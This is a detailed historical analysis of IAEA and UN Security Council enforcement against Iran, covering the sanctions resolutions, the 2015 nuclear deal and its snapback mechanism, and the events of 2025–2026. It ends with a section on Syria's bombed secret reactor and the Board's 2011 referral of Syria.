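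On 4 February 2006 the Board voted by 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council (the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2006)). Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. Of the countries whose own violations had gone unpunished, South Korea and Egypt voted in favour, while Libya abstained.

Iran retaliated for the referral to the Council by withdrawing the access it had granted voluntarily. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and by 12 February the agency had taken down every camera and seal that the basic safeguards agreement did not require, so inspectors could see less than before. On 11 February Iran fed uranium gas into a centrifuge at Natanz.

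### Six resolutions

In March, the Council's president issued a statement asking Iran to suspend enrichment. When Iran refused, the permanent members negotiated a series of resolutions, usually drafting them with Germany before showing them to the elected members.

| Resolution | Date and vote | What it added | What Russia and China kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 | 31 July 2006, 14–1 (Qatar against) | Legal duty to suspend enrichment by 31 August | Automatic sanctions if Iran refused |
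| 1737 | 23 December 2006, 15–0 | Ban on nuclear and missile supplies; asset freezes on 22 people and organisations | A compulsory travel ban; any obstacle to the Russian-built reactor at Bushehr |
| 1747 | 24 March 2007, 15–0 | Ban on Iranian arms exports; more asset freezes, including on Bank Sepah | A compulsory travel ban; binding limits on arms sales and loans to Iran |
| 1803 | 3 March 2008, 14–0 (Indonesia abstaining) | Travel ban on five people; "vigilance" over Iranian banks; some cargo inspections | Asset freezes on two large banks, Melli and Saderat |
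| 1835 | 27 September 2008, 15–0 | Nothing beyond repeating earlier demands | All new sanctions |
| 1929 | 9 June 2010, 12–2 (Brazil and Turkey against, Lebanon abstaining) | Ban on selling Iran most heavy weapons; ban on work on nuclear-capable missiles; a panel of experts | Limits on oil and gas; a complete arms embargo |

Russia and China agreed to sanctions partly because the other powers paired each penalty with an offer. In June 2006 the six governments promised Iran reactors, fuel and trade if it suspended enrichment, and the United States said it would join the talks on the same condition. Russia and China also insisted on acting only under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which excludes military force, and on wording that required a new decision before any further step. After the invasion of Iraq, they didn't want to vote for a resolution that the United States might later cite as permission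 to attack.

In December 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had stopped work on weapon design in 2003, which made the third round of sanctions harder to pass. Iran's own actions helped the last round, resolution 1929, to pass. In September 2009 Western leaders revealed that Iran was building a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow near Qom, and in February 2010 it began enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent. President Obama had also improved relations with Moscow, and in May his government lifted sanctions on several Russian firms, including the state arms exporter. China, which bought Iranian oil, protected its energy trade and investments. Brazil and Turkey had just negotiated a deal for Iran to send out some of its enriched uranium, and they voted against the resolution because the permanent members had pressed on with sanctions despite the deal.

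The first sanctions came less than eleven months after the referral, compared with more than thirteen years for North Korea. But Russia and China, which could veto sanctions as permanent members of the Security Council, agreed only after removing the measures that would have hurt Iran most.

### UN sanctions and oil sanctions

Governments imposed those measures outside the Council. In December 2011 the US Congress threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled oil payments through Iran's central bank. Countries could earn exemptions by steadily buying less Iranian oil. SWIFT, the Belgian company whose network carries payment messages between banks, disconnected the main Iranian banks in March 2012. The EU, which had been buying about a fifth of Iran's crude exports, banned imports from 1 July 2012.

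The rounded figures below, for crude oil exports and for centrifuges that IAEA inspectors counted, allow a rough comparison.

| Year | Main sanctions in force | Oil exports (barrels a day) | Centrifuges installed at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | First UN sanctions | 2.5 million | 3,000 |
| 2011 | All UN sanctions | 2.5 million | more than 8,000 |
| 2013 | UN sanctions, US banking sanctions, EU oil embargo | 1.1 to 1.2 million | 19,000 |

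Four rounds of UN sanctions did not reduce Iran's oil exports, but American and European sanctions cut them by more than half in two years. Iran's economy shrank by roughly 7 per cent in 2012. The UN resolutions helped support the American and European sanctions by giving governments legal and political cover. The preamble to resolution 1929, for example, noted a "potential connection" between Iran's energy revenues and its nuclear work, which the EU could build on. UN bans also made it harder for Iran to buy specialised steel and carbon fibre, although how many centrifuges this prevented is unknown.

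Neither the UN sanctions nor the oil sanctions stopped the programme. Iran added centrifuges under both, and faster under the oil sanctions. The one visible setback came around the end of 2009, when Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges to Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. But the sanctions gave Iran a reason to bargain over what it had built. Rouhani won the presidency in June 2013 after promising to get them lifted, and that November Iran accepted an interim freeze.

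American officials had also shifted, telling Iran in secret talks in Oman that they could accept some enrichment, which the Europeans had refused in 2005 and the Security Council had forbidden since 2006. Critics of the pressure campaign conclude that the powers could have limited Iran to a smaller programme ten years earlier. They may be right that Iran would have had fewer centrifuges, but in 2005 the Bush administration was not prepared to lift its sanctions in return, and Iran had much less to gain by accepting the kind of inspections it later agreed to.

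### What the 2015 deal exchanged

Iran, the five permanent members, Germany and the EU concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in Vienna on 14 July 2015. Iran accepted these main limits:

- It would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium, for ten years.
- It would enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent, the level for power-station fuel, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, for fifteen years.
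- It would stop enriching at Fordow for fifteen years and fill the core of the unfinished Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium, with concrete.
- It would apply the Additional Protocol again, and let the IAEA monitor centrifuge production for twenty years and uranium mills for twenty-five.

Samantha Power, the American ambassador, told the Security Council that the deal would remove 98 per cent of Iran's enriched uranium, cutting a stock large enough for ten weapons to a fraction of the amount needed for one (the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015)). American officials calculated that if Iran broke the deal, it would need about a year to produce enough uranium for a bomb, compared with two or three months before the deal.

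In return, the Council would end its sanctions, the EU would lift its oil embargo and the United States would stop penalising foreign companies for trading with Iran. The United States would still bar its own companies from most trade with Iran. Iran would also regain access to funds frozen abroad, and the US Treasury thought about $50 billion of this was usable. The relief started on 16 January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had completed the first steps.

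The dispute over Iran's alleged past nuclear weapons work also ended in a compromise. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued until 2009. The Board closed the file that month without a new finding of noncompliance.

### Snapback, clause by clause

Lifting the sanctions created a problem for the United States and the Europeans, because Russia or China could veto new ones if Iran cheated later. The fifteen members of the UN Security Council settled this in advance by unanimously adopting *Resolution 2231 (2015)* on 20 July 2015. Paragraphs 10 to 13 set out the procedure for restoring the sanctions.

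Paragraph 10 names the "JCPOA participants" as China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States, the EU and Iran, and encourages them to use the deal's own dispute procedure, which takes about five weeks. Under paragraph 11, any "participant State", which excludes the EU, may then notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The state doesn't need a finding by the Board, or even a report from inspectors. The Council promised to consider the views of the states involved and of an advisory board, but neither can stop the process.

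Within 30 days of the notification, the Council must vote on a draft resolution "to continue in effect the terminations", meaning to keep the old sanctions lifted. If no member has submitted such a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so. Under paragraph 12, if the Council "does not adopt" the draft, the provisions of all six resolutions from 1696 to 1929 apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. The sanctions would therefore return even if the president refused to call the vote.

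Suppose France notifies the Council on 1 March. If nobody else has submitted a draft by 11 March, the president has to submit one. The sanctions return at the end of 31 March unless the draft has passed. Under the ordinary rules, France would instead have to propose new sanctions. The table shows how the same fifteen members could vote in each case.

| Question before the Council | Votes | Result |
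|---|---|---|
| Impose sanctions? (ordinary procedure) | 13 for; Russia and China against | Vetoed, so no sanctions |
| Keep sanctions lifted? (snapback) | 14 for; France against | Vetoed, so sanctions return |
| Keep sanctions lifted? (snapback) | 8 for; 7 abstain | Short of nine votes, so sanctions return |
| Keep sanctions lifted? (snapback) | 9 for; 6 abstain, including France | Adopted, so sanctions stay lifted |

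Resolution 2231 left the Security Council's voting rules unchanged but had members vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back with its veto, and Russia and China could not use theirs to stop it. They could propose a different resolution, since paragraph 12 applies "unless the Security Council decides otherwise", but France could veto that too. Germany could start the process but had no veto, so it would need a permanent member to veto the resolution keeping sanctions lifted, or seven members to withhold their votes.

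Other clauses limited the procedure. Paragraph 13 allowed the complaining state to halt it by telling the Council that the problem was solved. Contracts signed before the sanctions returned would be protected if they had complied with the deal. Under paragraph 8, the whole arrangement, including snapback, would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's Adoption Day, unless a state had used snapback first. In paragraph 27, the Council declared that the deal set no precedent for any other country.

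Goldschmidt had proposed that the Council vote on penalties before a violation, and in Iran's case it did. This was possible because Iran wanted existing sanctions lifted, so the Western powers could withhold relief until they got the terms they wanted. But a participant could restore all six resolutions or none, so a modest breach was likely to go unanswered. Iran also stated that it would treat the return of any sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its side of the deal. The text did not settle whether a state that had left the deal could still use snapback. The United States tested this in 2020, and the Europeans used snapback successfully in 2025.

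### The American withdrawal

For two years the deal worked much as its negotiators had intended. Iran's oil exports recovered to about two million barrels a day. IAEA inspectors reported every quarter that Iran was within the limits on uranium enrichment and stocks. Iran slightly exceeded its 130-tonne limit on heavy water twice, in February and November 2016, and shipped out the excess.

Donald Trump had campaigned against the agreement, but his administration certified to Congress in April and July 2017 that Iran was complying. In October he refused to certify again, arguing that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up. He also objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. On 30 April 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, displayed documents that Israeli agents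 had taken from a Tehran warehouse. The documents added detail about the weapons work before 2003, and it was fair to ask why Iran had kept them, but they did not show a breach of the deal's limits.

Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal and would reimpose all its sanctions. The next day Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded ElBaradei at the IAEA, confirmed that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. Britain, France and Germany stayed in, but most large European companies left Iran because they could not risk losing the American market.

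Trump did not use snapback, which would have required him to notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. He could impose American banking sanctions without such a claim or a vote. Iran, as a participant, was entitled to notify the Council that the United States had broken the deal, but the procedure could only have restored UN sanctions on Iran. The Iranian government instead complained to the deal's joint commission and stayed within the main nuclear limits for another year.

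## Iran from 2018 to 2026: snapback, strikes and a second referral

In July 2019, a year after the United States left the nuclear deal, Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in announced steps. By then the IAEA had opened an investigation into nuclear work that Iran had hidden many years earlier. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance over that earlier work. Israel attacked the next day, saying that it had to stop Iran's current nuclear work.

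### Traces at undeclared sites

Documents that Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018 pointed to places where Iran had never declared any nuclear work. The IAEA (2025) reported to its Board that it had questioned Iran about four of them in 2019. Iran was still applying the Additional Protocol, so inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites. They took samples at Turquzabad, a district of Tehran, in 2019. In 2020, after Iran had kept them out for several months, they sampled Varamin and a site the agency called Marivan. They found particles of processed uranium at all three. Iran had already razed the fourth site, Lavisan-Shian.

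On 31 May 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, sent the Board a full assessment. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025), the agency connected the four sites with Iran's missing nuclear material for the first time. The agency concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin had belonged to an undeclared programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Malaya's *Damning IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* reports that in 2003 Iranian scientists at Lavisan-Shian at least twice used a disc of uranium metal to make neutron sources driven by explosives, a technique for starting the chain reaction in a bomb. Iran had stored material or contaminated equipment from the programme at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018, when it moved the items elsewhere. The agency did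 not know where they had gone.

Iran replied, in comments that the IAEA circulated, that its security services had found signs of sabotage at the contaminated sites. Sabotage could explain the particles, but not why Iran had cleared some of the sites before inspectors arrived. Iran also argued that the Board had closed the file on Iran's past work in December 2015. Inspectors collected these samples four and five years later, so the Board had not considered them.

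### Enrichment to 60 per cent

In December 2020, after the assassination of the scientist who had led Iran's old weapons work, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering faster enrichment and less inspection. Iran began enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021. In February it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and shut inspectors out of the workshops that made its centrifuges. It started enriching to 60 per cent in April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

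Uranium enriched to 60 per cent has already had well over nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed to reach the 90 per cent typical of a bomb, and a small plant could do the rest. Centrifuges enrich uranium by removing uranium-238. Natural uranium contains about 138 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. That ratio falls to two-thirds at 60 per cent enrichment and one-ninth at 90 per cent.

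The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little more than ten times the 25 kilograms the agency counts as enough for one weapon. No other country without nuclear weapons had made uranium enriched to that level.

The NPT does not forbid enrichment to 60 per cent, as Iran pointed out. The enrichment went far beyond what the 2015 deal allowed, but Iran had declared it and inspectors were measuring it, so it did not break the safeguards agreement. The Board could express concern about the stock but had to base a finding of non-compliance on something else. Snapback could have dealt with the enrichment directly, because any remaining participant in the deal could complain of "significant non-performance". Britain, France and Germany held back for years, partly because talks on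 reviving the deal continued until 2022 and partly because snapback could be used only once.

### The finding of 12 June 2025

The Board adopted its finding, published as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), on 12 June 2025. The finding rested on Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons, and that the matter raised questions within the Council's competence. It put off deciding the "timing and content" of its report to the Council, using the same phrase as when it delayed Iran's first referral in 2005. Nineteen states voted in favour and eleven abstained (Murphy, *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*, 2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against.

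The Board made the finding on 12 June 2025. In its resolution of 10 June 2026, published as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board only recalled that finding and regretted that Iran had not put matters right in the twelve months since. Davenport and Rostampour (2026), in Arms Control Today, instead date the finding to June 2026 and attribute it to Iran's refusal of access after the strikes.

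The Board made its finding a day before the first bomb fell, and the finding concerned cooperation that Iran had refused in peacetime. Iran now maintains that its supposed violations are a result of the attacks, as its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, argued in September 2026, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). That is a reasonable defence against the complaint that inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites, but not against the Board's earlier finding.

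Iran responded to the finding within hours by announcing that it would open a new enrichment site and install better centrifuges at Fordow, DW reported. It declared the new plant, at Isfahan, to the IAEA the same day. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

### What the strikes destroyed, and what inspectors lost

Israel attacked early on 13 June, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman. For twelve days it bombed nuclear plants, missile bases and air defences, and killed senior officers and nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States struck Isfahan and the enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz, using its heaviest bunker-piercing bombs on the latter two. President Trump said the programme had been "obliterated".

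The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). A year later the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which Grossi sent to the Board on 4 June, listed seven affected facilities that had held nuclear material, along with the unfinished reactor at Khondab, near Arak. In October 2026 Grossi said he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

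That is a real gain for anyone who wanted enrichment stopped. The cost was in what outsiders could know. Until June 2025 inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, and they had personally verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The agency's knowledge has shrunk since then:

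| Subject | What the IAEA knew | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60 per cent | 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025 | Amount and whereabouts unknown |
| Less enriched uranium gas | 8,599.6 kg on 13 June 2025 | Amount and whereabouts unknown |
| Bombed plants at Fordow and Natanz | Almost daily inspections across Iran's facilities | No access since the strikes |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared on 12 June 2025 | Never inspected; exact location unknown |
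| Centrifuge workshops | No access since February 2021 | Still no access |

The agency calls this a loss of continuity of knowledge. Inspectors keep a continuous record by counting material, sealing it and returning to check the seals, so that each count starts from the last. Once the record breaks, inspectors who return can establish only what is there that day. If they found 400 kilograms at Isfahan, they would have to work out whether the other 40 lay under rubble, had leaked from broken cylinders or had gone somewhere else.

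Before the war, Iran stored much of its 20 and 60 per cent uranium in tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite pictures showed vehicles moving regularly around the entrance, and asked to inspect. Iran replied that the tunnels had come under illegal attack. Outsiders also know little about Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington saw more road activity there in 2026 than in any earlier year, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. They could neither confirm nor rule out Israel's claim that Iran had moved centrifuges there, but they thought the site was not yet ready for enrichment.

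Satellite images cannot show what is inside a tunnel. The 1981 attack on Osirak also pushed work out of inspectors' sight, but Iraq at the time had the prospect of producing only a few kilograms of plutonium, while Iran already had enriched uranium when it was attacked in June 2025. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid, but it adopted no resolution after the 2025 strikes, in which the United States took part.

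### Snapback in 2020 and 2025

The United States had tried to bring back the UN sanctions five years earlier. The UN arms embargo on Iran was due to lapse in October 2020, and on 14 August the Trump administration asked the Council to extend it. Only the United States and the Dominican Republic voted for the draft. Russia and China voted against, and the other eleven members abstained.

On 20 August 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the UN Security Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. Under resolution 2231, a valid notice would start a thirty-day countdown to the return of UN sanctions, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States had left the deal in 2018, but its lawyers argued that it was still a "participant" because the resolution named it as one and nobody had amended the text. Thirteen of the other fourteen members, including Britain and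 France, rejected this argument. The Council's president, Indonesia's ambassador, declined to take further action, so members never voted on keeping the sanctions lifted.

On 19 September the United States announced that the sanctions were back. Secretary-General António Guterres said he could not act on the claim while its status was uncertain, and almost no other government applied the sanctions. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. A veto could not block the procedure, but nobody had the job of deciding whether a notification was valid, so the notice had no effect when nearly every member treated it as void.

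Britain, France and Germany had never left the deal, so they did not have that problem, but snapback would expire on 18 October 2025. On 28 August they notified the Council of Iran's non-performance. They offered to postpone the return of sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections, but the Europeans did not think this met their conditions.

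The Council voted twice:

| Date | Question | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Keep the sanctions lifted? | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 26 September 2025 | Postpone the decision for six months? | 4 | 9 | 2 |

Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria cast the four votes in favour both times. Each draft needed nine votes, so both would have failed even without a veto. The six old resolutions, including their demand that Iran suspend all enrichment, came back into force at the end of 27 September. The procedure worked as its drafters had intended, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes as permanent members to keep the resolutions from returning.

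Russia and China then refused to recognise the result. They argued that the Europeans had not kept their side of the deal or properly followed its dispute procedure, so their notification was void. In their view, resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, ending the Council's business with Iran. The Russian delegation told the Council this in September 2026, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

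The legal case against snapback looks poor. It resembles the argument that defeated the Americans in 2020, but this time the Europeans were still participants in the deal, the Council held the vote that the resolution required, and the UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as restored. Russia and China have less need of a strong legal case, though, because nobody can compel them to stop trading with Iran. They were also the suppliers that an arms ban most needed to reach.

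### A second war and a second referral

On 20 November 2025, the IAEA Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand that Iran account for its uranium and its bombed plants (JURIST, *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*, 2025). Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) describes the cancellation as a response to the vote. Inspectors still had some access, and by February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility at least once since the strikes, except a power station under construction (Newsday).

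The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and their first strikes killed Khamenei. The IAEA stopped all its inspections in Iran. The attackers hit nuclear sites again, according to the agency's report of 4 June. Satellite pictures showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to the heavy water plant at Khondab, which the agency does not classify as a nuclear facility. At Bushehr an attack damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but strikes resumed in the summer, and Iran says they hit safeguarded facilities too.

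The Board had meanwhile postponed its report to the Council in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026, each time to give Iran a chance to cooperate. The United States, Britain, France and Germany listed these delays in a statement published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They argued that the Statute made the report compulsory and that waiting had achieved nothing. On 9 September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. The remaining member could not vote because it was behind with its dues.

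The resolution also called on Iran to enter talks "without preconditions", and the four governments presented it as a procedural duty. It was bound to have little practical effect, because the Council had already restored every UN sanction it had ever imposed on Iran, and new ones would need the consent of Russia and China. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility". The argument for making the referral anyway is that the Board would otherwise have shown that a state can avoid a compulsory report by outlasting the members' patience.

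Eight days later the Council voted on whether to extend the panel of experts meant to monitor the restored sanctions. Snapback had revived the panel, but it never began work because the Council had not approved the members Guterres proposed. Its mandate was due to end on 26 September 2026, and the United States asked for another year. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the draft, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said the experts "would have shined the light" on forbidden dealings between Iran and its partners. The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, replied that the sanctions had no legal force and so needed no panel.

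Snapback's drafters had arranged for the sanctions to return and stay in force without a vote, but they left the panel, like the one on North Korea, dependent on renewal, so its renewal could be vetoed. The UN General Assembly debated the veto on 1 October (Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)), but it cannot overturn vetoes. France suggested a monitoring team outside the UN, modelled on the one for North Korea.

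The Council took up the referral on 27 October. Russia and China tried to keep it off the agenda but lost by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). The members had split the same way over the panel, but Russia and China could not veto this vote because it was procedural.

The meeting changed nothing. The Vietnamese outlet Báo Mới (2026) summarized the positions. Russia and Iran said the Council had finished with the matter in October 2025. China blamed the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal and the attacks on inspected plants. France warned that the missing uranium could in theory be enough for about ten bombs. The United States promised to work with other members on an independent body to monitor the sanctions.

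### Whether inspections help the attackers

Iran gives two reasons for keeping inspectors out, and they need separate answers. The first is that the war makes access impossible. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, made this argument to the Board in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026). He cited two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main agreement on how treaties work, that cover cases where performance becomes impossible or circumstances change fundamentally. He argued that Iran had not suspended its obligations but could not carry them out under bombardment. The agency itself had withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons.

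The four Western governments replied, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that no technical or nuclear safety reason now prevents inspectors from reaching the bombed plants, and that the agency is ready to return at short notice. They also hold that a state cannot suspend safeguards under any circumstances. Their claim about access sounds too confident, because strikes were still going on in September and a site can be free of radiation and still be a target. Najafi's argument is weaker as a reason for not sending the written report that the agency has requested since 2025 on the affected plants and the material in them, because Iran could send it without admitting anyone.

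Iran's second reason would explain why it has not sent the report. Iranian officials say that inspections give Iran's enemies a pretext and information. ABNA (2026), an Iranian news agency, reported an allegation that Grossi wants to visit the damaged plants so that Western governments can assess the damage and plan better attacks.

The agency's findings probably made the 2025 and 2026 wars easier to justify, but there is little sign that they caused either. The charge that they were a pretext rests largely on timing. Israel struck a day after the Board's finding in 2025, but Netanyahu said after the attack that he had ordered preparations the previous November. The 2026 war began a day after the agency circulated a report that drew attention to Isfahan (Cyprus Mail, *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan*, 2026). But the agency issues such a report before every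 quarterly Board meeting, and the United States had already massed forces in the region by then.

The charge about information is harder to dismiss. It fails for June 2025, because the locations of Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan had been public for years and Israel had its own spies in Iran. It is stronger for the uranium that survived. In November 2025 the Board asked Grossi to report the stockpile's "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels". His reports go to all 35 Board members, including the United States, and the Board has often published them. If the Iranians declared the stockpile honestly, a government at war with Iran would learn where to find the material it most wants to destroy. The fear has a precedent, because American intelligence used UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq for its own purposes.

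The United States made matters worse in November 2026 by offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran called the offer "appalling" and said it might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi wrote back that his staff would try to protect confidential information, The Business Times reported. But he has to give reports to member governments, and he cannot guarantee how they will use them.

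Staying silent is also risky for Iran. In 2003 American and British officials treated gaps in Iraq's records as proof that it was hiding weapons, and Trump has threatened for months to bomb Pickaxe Mountain because of what Iran might be keeping there. In practice, Iran risks attack whether it discloses where its uranium is or leaves others to guess.

Grossi has tried to get around this by asking for less at first. In his report of 13 November he encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. He also wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Inspectors had returned to Bushehr, where Iran and the agency were arranging to monitor spent fuel, but not to any of the bombed plants. Two days later, Iran's deputy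 foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said those plants would stay closed until the war had ended for good and the United States had met Iran's conditions.

Grossi told the Board's meeting on 18 November that he had received no information about the material or the damaged plants (JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026)). The next day the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". American aircraft had bombed a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island two days earlier.

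## Syria's secret reactor: bombed in 2007, referred in 2011, closed in 2026

On 9 September 2026, the day the Board referred Iran to the Council, it also closed its file on Syria. Syria had been secretly building a reactor near Deir ez-Zor, in the east of the country, when Israel bombed the site in September 2007. No inspector had ever seen the reactor. Syria then cleared the ruins and kept the IAEA away. In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance and referred it to the Council, which did not respond. Inspectors learned the extent of the project only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

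### The strike and the silence after it

Israel's best evidence came from a burglary in Vienna. In early March 2007 Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, was at an IAEA Board meeting when Israeli agents entered his home and copied files from his computer. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026), which takes this account from the writer David Makovsky, says the files included photographs from inside a building in the desert. The photographs helped confirm that the building resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. A reactor of that type has a graphite core and runs on natural uranium, so its owner can make plutonium without an enrichment plant.

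Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush preferred to expose the project and put diplomatic pressure on Syria, which Olmert thought would not be enough. Amos Yadlin, then head of Israeli military intelligence, later said his service thought Israel had about two months before the reactor started. Bombing it after that would have risked spreading radioactive material. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on the night of 5 September 2007.

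Israel did not acknowledge the raid until March 2018. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and levelled the site. The United States published its evidence on 24 April 2008, more than seven months after the strike, and said that North Korea had helped build the reactor. Israeli leaders had worried about how Assad would respond to a raid, and their silence probably made it easier for him not to retaliate. The silence also gave him time to clean up the site before anyone asked to inspect it.

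### One visit

IAEA inspectors went to the site in June 2008, the only time Assad's government let them see it. Their samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli munitions. The agency replied that the particles' chemical composition did not fit that explanation, but Othman rejected its conclusion and denied that inspectors had found graphite.

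Syria refused to let inspectors return or to show them other places that the agency thought were connected with the reactor. It had not accepted the Additional Protocol. The agency could still have demanded a special inspection, as it had in North Korea in 1993, and Washington urged it to. Yukiya Amano, who became director general in late 2009, never demanded one. He gave Syria about a year to explain itself while his staff tested the American evidence.

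### How the Board reached "very likely"

Mark Hibbs, a nuclear policy analyst who was in Vienna for the Board's meeting, described that work in *Problems Facing Syria's Referral to the UN Security Council* (Hibbs, 2011). The agency had very detailed photographs of the site taken over several years, and it compared the layout with what it knew of North Korea's reactor. It then looked for evidence that had not come from American intelligence and found some in unclassified French satellite radar data. Amano had good reason to be careful after the false American claims about Iraq.

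On 24 May 2011 Amano reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor. According to *The IAEA and Syria* (Hibbs, 2011), the agency told member states that its safeguards experts were virtually certain, and that cautious lawyers had added the qualification.

On 9 June, the Board found that Syria had broken its safeguards agreement by building a reactor without declaring it or supplying its design. The IAEA published the resolution as *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). The Board did not have to prove that Syria had put nuclear material into the building, because building it in secret was already a breach, which had not been the case for Iran at Natanz.

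| Vote | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| For | 17 | The 13 sponsors (European states, Australia, Canada, South Korea and the United States), Cameroon, Japan, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| Against | 6 | Azerbaijan, China, Ecuador, Pakistan, Russia, Venezuela |
| Abstained | 11 | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, India, Jordan, Kenya, Niger, Peru, South Africa, Tunisia, Ukraine |
| Absent | 1 | Mongolia |

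The resolution passed by almost three to one, but fewer than half of the board's 35 members voted for it. Under the OPCW's rule, it would have needed seven more votes.

Several non-aligned governments argued that "very likely" was too weak a basis for a finding. Some people at the meeting told Hibbs that the case would have been more credible if Amano had requested a special inspection and Syria had refused. Syria had promised in late May to cooperate fully, and its defenders wanted to give it the chance to do so.

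Other objections concerned the Council. The resolution mentioned "concerns regarding the maintenance of international peace and security", which is close to the grounds for sanctions or force under Chapter VII. Many members could not see how a reactor that no longer existed threatened the peace. At the time, Assad was violently suppressing protests, France and Britain were promoting a Council resolution against him, and NATO was bombing Libya. One non-aligned ambassador told Hibbs that the real purpose was "regime change".

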